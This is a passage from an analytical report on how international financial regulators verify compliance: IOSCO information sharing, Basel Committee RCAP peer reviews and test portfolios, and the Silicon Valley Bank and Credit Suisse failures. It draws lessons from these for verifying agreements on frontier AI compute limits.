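Signatories made 520 requests for assistance in 2006, 1,600 in 2010 and 2,090 in 2011, according to IOSCO's statement on Finextra. In 2012 they used the memorandum in the scandal over banks' manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. By IOSCO's count, they exchanged information under the two memoranda 6,359 times in 2024 and have done so about 63,000 times since 2002. The number of signatories doubled between 2010 and 2024, to 130, while requests roughly quadrupled, so the average rose from about 25 requests per signatory to about 49. Regulators evidently find the arrangement useful, although these figures do not cover how many answers were complete or how many cases ended in a penalty.

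A regulator has a selfish reason to take part, because the evidence it receives helps it win its own cases. The reciprocity that Slaughter described also gives it a reason to answer requests. According to IOSCO's guide, in many jurisdictions a regulator deciding whether to help considers how willing the other regulator is to cooperate, so the situation is close to the assurance game.

The exchange is less balanced for a small financial centre where many foreigners register companies but few people invest. Its regulator is likely to receive far more requests than it sends, and some of the centre's business may depend on secrecy. Verdier found that networks struggled in the case of offshore centres, and reciprocity alone would give these centres little reason to sign. Some have signed anyway. Guernsey joined the enhanced memorandum in 2024, and Belize became the newest signatory of the 2002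 text in May 2026, as Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) records. IOSCO's work plan for 2026 had put the total at 131 signatories.

Regular use also reveals some failures that the entrance examination misses. A regulator that asks for account records and receives none knows at once that something is wrong. It can take the matter to the Monitoring Group, to which all signatories belong. The group can recommend extra time, a full peer review, a public notice, suspension or expulsion, and the three chairs who admit new signatories decide. In 2024 IOSCO's Board approved a handbook with time limits for handling such cases. Under Basel I, by contrast, foreign supervisors had no routine occasion to discover that a Japanese bank was carrying bad loans at full value.

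### What it cannot do

A regulator can request help only if it already suspects a breach. It must describe the facts under investigation, the laws that may have been broken and why the evidence would help. If nobody in Ontario notices the unusual share purchase, Singapore's regulator receives no request. Signatories also promise to make reasonable efforts to share useful information without being asked, but none may search for evidence in another's territory. Staff chosen by the local regulator collect the evidence, and a foreign official can sit in on an interview only where local law allows. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, visits declared sites whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

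A regulator may also refuse to help if helping would break its own country's law, if its country has already begun to prosecute the same people over the same facts, or if the request does not follow the memorandum's terms. Another ground for refusal is "public interest or essential national interest", from which the 2016 text dropped "essential". The regulator has to explain a refusal and consult the regulator that asked, but nobody can compel it to hand over the evidence. Because requests are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell how often regulators refuse.

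In most securities cases, a government would gain little by refusing to share information, since it has little interest in protecting an insider trader. A network of AI safety institutes could adopt a similar entry test, requiring each institute to identify the statute that lets it demand a developer's training records. But a government might well consider its leading developer's records a matter of national interest, and IOSCO's terms would then allow its regulator to withhold them from every other member.

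## The Basel Committee's peer reviews of national rules

IOSCO's reviewers check a regulator's legal powers before it signs the information-sharing agreement. The Basel Committee had to check the wording of national rules. The standards it wrote after the 2008 financial crisis, known as Basel III, were full of formulas and definitions, and a country could weaken them by changing a few words in its own rulebook. In 2012 the Committee began grading each country's rules through peer reviews under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP).

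Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, recall that the Committee had never peer-reviewed its members before. It had let each country implement the standards as it saw fit, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank carried out any outside assessment. Byres, a former secretary general of the Committee, and Das write that the reviews met some resistance as memories of the crisis faded, with some members putting national interests first and others complaining that the reviews were too mechanical.

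### How a review works

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the current procedure, which takes about a year. The country under review first compares its rules with the Basel text and submits the results. The Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and the secretariat recruits independent assessors from the staff of members and observers. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically needs six assessors. Leverage ratio reviews usually have four, who cover several countries at once.

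The team leader and the country then agree on a scoping note. It lists the standards under review, the timetable and the banks whose figures the team will use to test how much each gap matters. Together, these banks should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the country's banks that are subject to the standard. The country therefore has a say in which banks the team chooses, although the secretariat can make recommendations to avoid a biased sample.

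Two assessors cover each part of the standard. The first compares the national rules with the Basel text line by line and flags anything that does not clearly comply. The second reviews the flagged items and removes those where different wording leads to the same result. The second assessor does not normally reread the whole regulation, so a gap that the first one overlooks could go unnoticed. The team sends the remaining items to the country's officials and asks for explanations and data. It may also visit the country, and it can meet bankers without their regulators present.

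A national rule counts only if it is public and if banks and supervisors treat it as binding. The key requirements should be in laws or regulations that a court would be expected to uphold. A regulator cannot fill a gap by promising that its examiners privately insist on the missing requirement.

For each gap, the team estimates how much higher the sample banks' capital ratios are than they would be under the Basel text. It also considers whether a gap that is harmless today could become important within three years, for example if banks expand a line of business that benefits from it. If the team cannot calculate the effect, it relies on expert judgement.

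Small gaps can matter in combination. Many large banks calculate their risk-weighted assets with their own models, but the latest Basel rules set a floor under the result, based on a standard method. Suppose a bank's models give $100 billion and the national version of the floor is $97 billion, because two gaps in the rules each lower it by $2 billion. Correcting one gap would raise the floor to $99 billion and leave the bank's capital requirement unchanged, but correcting both would raise it to $101 billion, and the bank would need more capital. For the overall grade, the team therefore calculates the effect of removing all the gaps at once.

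The country sees a draft report with preliminary grades and can still amend its rules before a cut-off date, which falls two and a half to three months before publication. Any amendment must be final by then, although banks may get a short transitional period, in principle no longer than six months. If the country needs more time for an important correction, the Committee can postpone the cut-off, ordinarily by no more than three months.

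A separate review team of three or four people then checks whether the grades fit the evidence, and the report goes to the full Committee. The Committee approves it by consensus, but the country under review takes no part and so cannot veto its own grade. If the other members disagree, the minority's views appear in footnotes. The Committee publishes the report with the country's response.

### How the team decides on a grade

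The team grades each component of the standard and then the rules as a whole. It uses the same four grades for both.

| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or on fair competition between countries' banks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or very unlikely |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant (before 2025, "materially non-compliant") | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

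The Basel Committee's handbook does not define "limited", "significant" or "severe" in numbers, so grading relies heavily on the team's judgement. The team starts with the gaps it can measure. Gaps it can't measure may then lower the grade but not raise it. A country gets no credit for being stricter than Basel elsewhere. The overall grade should be at most one notch above the lowest component grade, although the team may depart from this guidance if it explains why.

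Suppose a country requires core capital of 4% of a bank's exposures, while Basel requires 3%, but lets banks leave certain lending commitments out of the calculation. Its largest bank has core capital of $40 billion and exposures of $1 trillion, including $60 billion of these commitments. The bank's leverage ratio is 4% by Basel's definition, but it reports 4.26% because the national rule counts only $940 billion of its exposures. The rule is also unclear about when a bank may offset what it owes a trading partner against what the partner owes it, and the review team can't tell how much difference this makes.

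| Component of the leverage ratio standard | What the team finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and calculation | No gaps; the minimum is stricter than Basel's | Compliant |
| Exposure measurement | Missing commitments, with a limited effect; unclear offsetting rule, with a possibly large effect | Partially non-compliant |
| Extra requirements for the largest banks | No gaps | Compliant |
| Disclosure | No gaps | Compliant |

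If the missing commitments were the only gap, exposure measurement would have been graded largely compliant, but the unclear offsetting rule lowers that grade by one notch. The overall grade can then be no better than largely compliant, and it is partially non-compliant if the team judges that the two gaps together significantly affect the banking system.

A bank with more than a quarter of its exposures in the omitted commitments would need less capital under the national rule than under Basel's, even though the bank here needs more ($37.6 billion rather than $30 billion). Investors would also find it hard to compare the country's banks with foreign ones.

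### The American review of 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Committee published its reviews of capital rules in the United States and the European Union. At the time, the third grade still had its old name.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 components | 8 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 components | 4 components |
| Materially non-compliant | Securitisation; standard method for market risk | Banks' own models for credit risk |
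| Non-compliant | None | Counterparty credit risk |
| Not applicable | 1 component | None |
| Overall grade | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

Both overall grades are exactly one notch above the worst component, the highest that the current guidance would normally allow.

Mark Branson, the head of Switzerland's financial regulator, led the review of the American rules. Five of his seven experts came from the European Commission or EU countries, even though another team was grading the EU's rules at the same time. His team's findings appear in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014).

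The gap in the securitisation rules arose because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred American regulators from relying on credit ratings. Banks securitise loans by bundling them and selling claims on the payments, and the Basel standard used ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed against such claims. The American regulators used a formula of their own instead. For securitisations outside the banks' trading activities, the formula raised risk-weighted amounts by an average of 14.5% across nine banks, but it reduced them by more than 30% at three banks, including one where they fell by 52%. In the trading business, the American approach increased one bank's capital ratio by 0.79 percentage points. The team graded the component materially non-compliant because of its effect on these few banks, although the American rules were stricter on average.

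The gap in the market risk rules concerned securitisations. A bank may hold some securitisations and bet that others will fall in price. Suppose the first group requires $60 million of capital and the second $40 million. Basel requires the bank to hold the sum, $100 million, but a temporary provision had allowed it to hold only the larger amount, $60 million. The United States had made this provision permanent. The provision raised capital ratios at the most affected banks by 0.23 percentage points.

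The US agencies accepted the securitisation finding but did not fully agree with it. They pointed out that their formula usually required more capital and that the Committee was rewriting its own standard along similar lines. The reviewers also expected the new standard, which the Committee published later that month, to include a version of the American formula. The agencies said they had kept the temporary provision on market risk because they had expected the Committee to finish revising that standard sooner. They promised to consider changing both rules once the Committee had finished.

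The agencies moved faster on a third problem. Basel sets detailed conditions for banks that use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. The United States had left many of these conditions out of its regulations and relied on examiners to enforce them, partly through instructions that were generally not public. The review team did not count these instructions as binding rules. On 18 November 2014, after the team had finished its assessment, the agencies proposed adding several of the missing conditions to the regulations. The Committee extended the cut-off date to the end of November, and the component was graded largely compliant. The reviewers said they would otherwise have taken a more conservative view.

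The grade therefore rested partly on a proposal, which the agencies did not finalize until July 2015. The current handbook requires corrections to be final by the cut-off date. The case is still good evidence that a review can change a large country's rules, because the agencies published the proposal specifically to address the team's findings.

### The European review of 2014

In Europe the largest gap concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. If an airline owes a bank money on such a contract and the airline's finances weaken, the contract loses value for the bank even if the airline never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this loss, a requirement called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) gave this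 component of the EU's rules the lowest grade because EU law exempted banks from the charge on certain contracts with companies and public bodies.

The American rules also left some banks without a separate CVA charge, because only the advanced methods included one and seven of the fifteen largest internationally active banks did not yet have permission to use them. The reviewers considered this contrary to the spirit of the standard but noted that the problem would disappear once the banks got permission. The EU's exemption was in legislation and would not end on its own.

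The second European gap affected banks that used their own models for credit risk. EU law allowed them to hold less capital than Basel required against some loans to governments, companies and small and medium-sized businesses. For example, it multiplied the capital requirement for many loans to these smaller businesses by 0.7619. A loan that would have needed €80,000 of capital needed about €61,000.

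Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes these as political choices in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. EU lawmakers had changed the rules to encourage banks to lend to governments and companies, some of which were struggling after the euro crisis. In its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission welcomed the reviews but stressed that the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks. It also defended the discount for smaller businesses as deliberate. Bruegel argues that the contested exceptions would have complied with the Basel standard if the EU had limited them to small and medium-sized banks.

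Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament reacted more angrily, calling the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency" and insisting that it could not change decisions taken democratically by EU institutions. They were right that it had no such power. The review team's report listed eleven issues for the EU to consider, but these were not binding, and the Committee avoided even calling them recommendations.

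Fitch, a credit rating agency, concluded that the EU would have to amend its main banking regulation to close all the major gaps, as The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reports. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the change. Bruegel's analysis suggested that the European Central Bank, which had just become the supervisor of the euro area's banks, could act more quickly by using its discretion to demand more capital. But the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, advised that supervisors could not use extra requirements to undo most of an exemption that EU law had granted, which left even supervisors who agreed with the Basel reviewers little room to act on their findings.

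When the EU revised the regulation in 2019, it kept the CVA exemption and extended the discount to larger loans to small and medium-sized businesses.

The European review also shows how much the grades depend on judgement and persuasion. In a preliminary review in 2012, a different team had graded the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant, mainly because of how it treated banks' insurance subsidiaries and the capital of cooperative banks. The final review graded this component largely compliant. According to Bruegel's analysis, EU negotiators apparently convinced the team that these treatments had a smaller effect than first thought. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the EU presented new data that justified the change or simply argued well.

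### Rules corrected during reviews

The best evidence for the programme is the number of rules that countries changed while under review. Investment Executive reported that by December 2016 the Committee had reviewed all its members' capital rules and found more than 1,000 deviations from the standards, most of which the countries corrected during the reviews. The EU countries shared one review, so there were nineteen in all, with an average of more than 50 deviations each.

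Hong Kong and Mexico changed their capital rules during their reviews, and their March 2015 grades reflected the changes, according to Philstar's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015). Hong Kong was graded compliant on 12 of 13 components. Indonesia amended its rules during 2016 to address differences from the Basel framework and was graded largely compliant, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee releases assessments on Indonesia, Japan and Singapore*.

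The programme probably deserves much of the credit for these changes, because so many were made during reviews, though the countries might have made some of them anyway. Its self-assessment requires officials to compare their rules with the Basel text before the reviewers arrive, so they may find gaps on their own. The fixed cut-off date also gives a ministry or central bank a reason to act before its foreign colleagues publish a grade.

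The total gives the same weight to an ambiguous phrase as to a rule that moves a bank's capital ratio by half a percentage point, so it is less useful as a measure of safety. Some of the most important gaps remained. American regulators could propose new conditions for banks' models within months because they write those rules themselves, but they had no authority to repeal the ban on credit ratings, and European supervisors had none to remove the CVA exemption. Lack of authority does not explain every gap, since the American regulators could have ended the temporary market risk provision but chose to wait for the Committee's new standard.

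The most lenient rules relative to Basel were also in two of the largest markets. Before December 2014 the Committee had published final reviews of seven other members (Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada) and had graded all of them compliant. A smaller financial centre that received a poor grade might worry that foreign regulators would no longer welcome its banks. Few countries could realistically keep out American or European banks. The Committee also has no penalty of its own like the loss of votes that IOSCO imposed on its non-signatories.

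The EU did risk losing influence. Bruegel's analysis quotes a senior policymaker as saying that "compliance is influence", meaning that a country that applies the agreed standards faithfully has more influence when the Committee writes new ones. Investors may also care, since a capital ratio calculated under more lenient rules is less informative about a bank's strength. Neither concern was enough to make the EU give up its exceptions.

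Pressure also weakens after publication. A country has to report on its follow-up only if it changes its rules. It can ask for a better grade, and the secretariat then examines the new rules before the Committee decides. In March 2017 the Committee published progress reports by 14 members, including the United States and the EU, but said it had not reviewed or evaluated the actions they described (Basel Committee, 2017). However, a full follow-up assessment of Japan in 2016 found that it had dealt with some of the problems identified in 2012.

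The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists all published reviews and includes no second assessment of American or European capital rules. Reviewers had returned to both jurisdictions to examine other standards, such as those on liquidity, which require a bank to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a sudden withdrawal of funds. Members began a new round of reviews in 2025, covering the leverage ratio and the later changes to risk-weighted assets. A country that has not published its final rules by a set date will get the lowest grade by default.

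### What the reviews do not cover

In this part of RCAP, reviewers address the first of the three questions about compliance, whether the national rules, as written, comply with the Basel standard. The Basel Committee's handbook excludes the effectiveness of supervision from the review. If a regulation complies with the standard, reviewers are not expected to check whether banks follow it. The Committee separately examines some results at individual banks, for instance by asking them to calculate the risk of identical test portfolios. The IMF and the World Bank assess how well countries supervise their banks.

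The American review also excluded the capital levels of individual banks and whether they correctly identified loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay. Failure to identify such loans was the weak point in Japan in the 1990s, and a modern RCAP team would not have looked for it.

Even when reviewers use figures from real banks, they depend on the country to provide them. The US agencies supplied the data for the 2014 review and calculated how much the gaps mattered. For individual findings they typically used nine of the fifteen large banks, which the agencies had selected as the most relevant. The review team partly made up for this by putting the burden of proof on the agencies, so it could treat a gap as important if they could not show otherwise. This gives a country a reason to provide good data, but it does not let reviewers detect false figures that a bank has given its own regulator.

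Governments could use the same procedure to compare their laws on frontier AI. Suppose they agreed to cap training compute at 10^27 operations, and one country's law did not count the operations that a developer used to generate training data. Reviewers comparing the law with the agreement could find the exemption, ask the country's largest developers for figures and calculate how far the exemption let them exceed the cap. But a country whose law matched the agreement could be graded compliant even if a developer there left a data centre out of its report to the national regulator.

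## Checking results as well as rules: the 2013 test portfolios and Silicon Valley Bank

Even if two countries adopt the same Basel text into law, their banks can hold very different amounts of capital against the same risk, because the standard lets large banks estimate much of that risk with their own models. A peer review of the rules would not reveal this, so the Basel Committee's *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) also provides for separate studies of the results inside banks. The Committee published three of these studies in 2013.

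### One portfolio, many models

A bank that reports low risk-weighted assets may hold safe investments, or it may have a lenient model. The Committee first tried to distinguish the two using banks' public accounts, but these contained too little information. It then gave a group of banks identical hypothetical portfolios to assess, so any difference in the results had to come from the banks' models or their supervisors' decisions.

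The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013) gives the results of the first exercise, which covered trading activities. Fifteen internationally active banks ran 26 test portfolios through their own models over 20 trading days. The portfolios were mostly simple positions in shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and corporate credit. One of the main measures was value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a 1% chance of exceeding over a set period. The bank multiplies this estimate by a number, which its supervisor can raise, to get a capital requirement. If the estimate is $10 million, raising the multiplier from 3 to 4 increases the requirement from $30 million to $40 million.

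The Committee found a substantial gap between the lowest and highest results for a diversified portfolio. Supervisors' multipliers alone accounted for about a quarter of the total variation. Other supervisory decisions added to it, such as not letting banks assume that losses on one type of risk would be partly offset by gains on another. Most of the remaining variation came from a few modelling choices, such as how many years of past prices a bank used. Supervisors' interventions usually raised capital requirements, so part of the spread reflected strictness rather than laxity. But supervisors rarely disclosed what they had required of an individual bank, so investors comparing two banks could not correct for it.

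In December the Basel Committee reported on a second round with 17 banks from nine jurisdictions and more complex portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the average. If the average requirement was $100 million, a bank one standard deviation below it would have needed $70–76 million. The Committee then recalculated value-at-risk using the same length of price history for every bank and the same method for two further steps. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest arose because the banks had calculated different past profits and losses for the same positions.

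An international team of supervisors also visited six of the banks to question them about their models. This put foreign officials inside the banks, as an inspectorate would, but their purpose was to understand the differences. The Committee did not judge whether any model was correct or whether any supervisor had complied with the standard.

### What a 10% capital ratio can mean

The July study, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), dealt with credit risk. The Committee used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and compared how 32 large international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies.

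Most of the variation among the 100 banks reflected real differences in their assets, as intended under the capital rules. A smaller but still material part came from the practices of banks and supervisors. The 32 banks in the comparison largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but they disagreed on the probability of default and on the share of a loan that the bank would lose after a default. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises in proportion to the second estimate, so a bank that expects to lose 40% of a defaulted loan needs twice as much capital for it as a bank that expects to lose 20%, even if both rank the borrower the same.

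The Committee calculated that these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction for some outlying banks, though most banks fell within a narrower range. For example, a bank might have $10 billion of capital and, on typical estimates, $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. With the same loans and capital, it would report about $83 billion of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 12% on the most lenient estimates, or $125 billion and 8% on the strictest.

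The spread was widest for loans to governments and narrowest for loans to companies. Governments and large banks seldom default, so a bank has little experience for estimating its losses on loans to them, and a supervisor has little evidence to prove the estimates wrong. The exercise could identify a bank whose estimates were far from the others', but it could not show whether that bank or the others had misjudged the risk. It did give supervisors a list of banks whose estimates needed explaining, which they had lacked before. The Committee said that supervisors and banks were already using the results to make banks' estimates more consistent.

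### From the tests to the output floor

In October 2013 the Committee proposed tighter limits on trading models. It wanted to fix several of the modelling choices its tests had identified, restrict the benefit banks could claim from diversification, and ban models for one complex group of securitisation positions.

The final part of Basel III, agreed in December 2017, went further. Banks could no longer use their own models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or system failures, or for most of their shareholdings. For loans to other banks and to large companies, they could still estimate the probability of default but no longer the loss that would follow. The Committee also set the output floor, the minimum for the results of banks' own models, at 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If a bank's models produce $100 billion and the standard method produces $160 billion,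 the floor is $116 billion. With $10 billion of capital, the bank's capital ratio drops from 10% to 8.6%.

The floor leaves banks free to disagree about risk but limits how much they can gain from it. However, a bank whose loans really are very safe gets no credit for that beyond a certain point. In its December 2013 study, the Committee noted that if all banks modelled risk in the same way, they could make the financial system less stable. It also warned that a floor might not reduce variation if it depended on banks' own models, a problem that the 2017 design largely avoids by using the standard method.

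The tests gave the Committee evidence of a weakness that no comparison of legal texts would have found, and it changed the standard in response. In 2013 it intended to carry out such studies regularly. The Committee now says on its web page *RCAP Thematic assessments* that it can't assess consistency again until members have fully implemented the changes to risk-weighted assets, so delay in adopting a standard also delays the check on whether it works.

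AI regulators could borrow the method, and several teams already evaluate the same model in the AI safety institutes' joint tests. To check a cap on training compute, a network could send every national regulator the records of the same invented training run and ask how many operations each would count. If one regulator left out abandoned experiments and another included them, their answers would reveal the difference, but the exercise would not detect a real training run that a developer had concealed.

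### Silicon Valley Bank and the rules of 2019

The banks in the 2013 studies were large and international. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day.

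Basel III has a standard for such emergencies, the liquidity coverage ratio. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover at least 100% of the net outflow of money that the standard assumes for a 30-day crisis. The United States introduced it in 2015 for banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Foreign reviewers gave the American rule the top grade in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III LCR regulations* (2017).

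A year later Congress raised the general threshold for stricter bank regulation from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the regulators sorted large banks into four categories and exempted most banks in the lowest, Category IV, from the liquidity ratio. SVB later entered this category, where banks had to meet a reduced version of the ratio once they had $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, broadly money from sources other than ordinary retail depositors. SVB reached that amount in December 2022, but the requirement would not have applied to it until October 2023.

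Under the older rules, SVB would have been subject to the full standard because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. After the bank failed, the Federal Reserve calculated both versions of the ratio from SVB's own reports.

| End of month | Reduced ratio | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 102.5% | 73.2% |
| December 2022 | 103.1% | 90.8% |
| February 2023 | 102.5% | 82.6% |

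SVB would have passed the reduced version in every month from March 2022 onwards but failed the full version in all of them. It would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets to meet the full version in December 2022, and $14 billion more in February 2023. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that the comparison is hypothetical, since a bank that faced the old thresholds might have kept its foreign business small enough to avoid them.

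Even full compliance with the standard might not have saved the bank. Closing the gap of 17.4 percentage points would have taken $14 billion, which implies that the standard assumed an outflow of about $80 billion over 30 days, whereas SVB faced the loss of roughly $140 billion in two days. The stronger argument for the full standard is that it would have forced the bank to publish its ratio every quarter and deal with a shortfall long before March 2023.

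The capital rules also gave little warning. SVB reported a core capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, well above its minimum. The 2019 rules let it leave out unrealised losses on bonds that it might sell. Including them would have reduced the ratio to 10.4%. Japan had negotiated a similar allowance in the 1980s, to count part of its banks' unrealised gains. But neither the 2019 rules nor the ones they replaced required SVB to deduct its losses on bonds that it said it would hold until they matured. Those losses were about $15 billion, almost as much as its capital.

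### Why the peer reviewers did not examine SVB

By coincidence, the Committee was reviewing another American liquidity rule at the time, the net stable funding ratio, which requires a bank to finance hard-to-sell assets with money that is likely to stay for at least a year. The reviewers assessed the rule as it stood on 15 March 2023, five days after SVB closed.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel NSFR regulations* (2023) graded the rule largely compliant. It gave the component on the rule's scope the top grade, although it noted the four categories as an observation. Its sample was eight internationally active banks, which held about 99% of the assets of all such American banks. SVB did not count as internationally active. Since 2019 an American bank has counted only if it is one of the giant banks in Category I, has at least $700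 billion in assets, or has at least $75 billion in cross-border activity.

The grade followed from the reviewers' terms of reference, since the Committee writes its standards for internationally active banks. The Federal Reserve also estimated that SVB would have passed this ratio. The case still shows a weakness in the review method. In 2017 the United States counted any bank with $10 billion in foreign exposure as internationally active, a definition that would have covered SVB in 2020. The United States had changed the definition by the next liquidity review, and reviewers who accepted the new one had no reason to look at a bank of SVB's size. Under a frontier AI limit, a government could remove a developer from foreign reviewers' view in the same way, by raising the threshold at which its law applies.

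In 2023 American regulators proposed new capital rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, partly in response to that year's bank failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*. A later proposal made the new method of calculating capital compulsory only for banks in Categories I and II, as the consultancy Forvis Mazars explains in *Basel III*, so a bank like SVB would again fall outside it. Forvis Mazars is right that this is closer to the original purpose of the Basel standards, but SVB's failure shows that a mainly domestic bank can also cause a crisis.

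### Supervisors who saw the problems

Supervisors knew about some of SVB's weaknesses before it failed. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct. According to its *Key Takeaways*, in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners identified deficiencies in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but SVB failed before they had finished doing so.

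SVB also failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a period of heavy withdrawals. It responded by changing some of its assumptions so that the measured risk fell. Supervisors continued to rate its liquidity satisfactory. They were similarly patient about its management. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* recounts that one supervisory letter raised two formal concerns about basic lending controls, yet the bank kept its satisfactory rating.

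The Federal Reserve blamed several things for this hesitation. Supervisors worked by consensus and kept gathering evidence when they should have acted. The bank's good ratings from when it was small made a downgrade harder to justify. Policy also changed after 2018, as senior officials wanted to reduce the burden on banks and expected supervisors to meet a higher standard of proof. Staff did not want to seem to be imposing large-bank standards on a smaller bank.

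European supervisors who wanted to undo the EU's exemption for derivatives lacked the legal authority. The Federal Reserve had statutory powers over SVB, access to its records and examiners who understood part of the problem, but still did not make the bank fix it in time. An international inspectorate might have been less exposed to pressure from Washington, but it would not necessarily have acted faster, since inspectors who report to a board of governments also have to gather evidence and persuade others to use it.

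The Federal Reserve's criticism of the looser rules is more open to dispute. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases rather than the 2018 reform. Rising rates caused the losses on SVB's bonds, but they affected every bank, and they do not explain why SVB had removed its protection against them or why its supervisors waited. The Federal Reserve says only that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, and accepts that they "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

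### Credit Suisse and the evidence from 86 countries

Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important international banks, failed in the same month without any such exemption. Basel reviewers had graded Switzerland's capital rules compliant, and at the end of 2022 the bank reported a core capital ratio of 14.1% and a liquidity coverage ratio of 144%. But after years of scandals and losses, its customers had been withdrawing money for months. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss regulator and central bank stated that it met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later UBS, its main Swiss rival, agreed to take it over in a government-arranged rescue. Reviewers could have checked both the rules and the reported ratios without finding a problem.

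Two failures are too few to show whether good grades generally go with safer banks. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2010) tests this with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. The IMF and the World Bank grade countries against the Core Principles, the Basel Committee's standards for how countries supervise banks, which cover matters such as a supervisor's powers and independence.

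The study compared banks' Z-scores, which measure how far a bank is from insolvency, with their countries' compliance. A Z-score is the sum of a bank's return on assets and its capital as a share of assets, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 2% has a Z-score of 5, meaning that its returns would have to fall by five standard deviations to wipe out its capital.

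Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between these scores and either the overall compliance index or its individual components. They also found no link when they calculated a Z-score for each country's banking system as a whole. Supervision may still be useful. Countries with fragile banks may have worked harder to improve their grades, which would hide a real benefit, and a Z-score relies on accounts that can overstate a bank's capital, as Japanese banks' accounts did in the 1990s. The study also predates RCAP and used different grades, which covered the quality of supervision, as RCAP does not. Even so, higher grades were not reliably associated with sounder banks.

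## The Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force: reviews without and with a penalty

Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have promised to let the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial systems, and to let officials from other members review how they responded to the results. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews countries in a similar way. Both bodies rely on soft law, and neither can fine anyone. A country that does badly in an FSB review receives a recommendation, but one that does badly in an FATF review can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks and investors wary of it.

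### How the FSB reviews its members

The FSB charter has no legal force, but it commits members to peer reviews and to monitoring of the reforms they have agreed to. The FSB's guide to this work, *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, describes peer reviews as "an obligation of membership". A government that refused one would embarrass itself and might lose influence, but nobody could take it to court.

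In January 2010 the members went further and promised to "lead by example" by undergoing an IMF and World Bank assessment every five years and publishing the detailed results. The promise to publish was a real concession, because for most countries these assessments are voluntary and a government can choose not to publish an unflattering one.

A country review usually starts from the latest of these assessments. A team of officials from other members picks a few of its main topics, asks the national authorities what they have changed since, and drafts a report. A standing committee discusses the draft before the FSB publishes it. The report contains recommendations but no overall grade like the Basel Committee's. The FSB's plenary adopts reports by consensus, and the FSB's charter, unlike the Basel Committee's handbook, does not exclude the country under review from the consensus. In a thematic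 review, the FSB compares all its members on one subject.

The FSB carried out a country review of Switzerland after Credit Suisse failed. In February 2024 it recommended stronger powers for the Swiss regulator, FINMA, to intervene early at a troubled bank, more resources for the authorities that prepare for a large bank's failure, and stronger arrangements for lending to a bank during a rescue. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed letting FINMA fine banks and making senior bankers answerable for their own areas. It also proposed that UBS hold much more capital against its foreign subsidiaries, which UBS opposed. The new powers needed parliament's approval.

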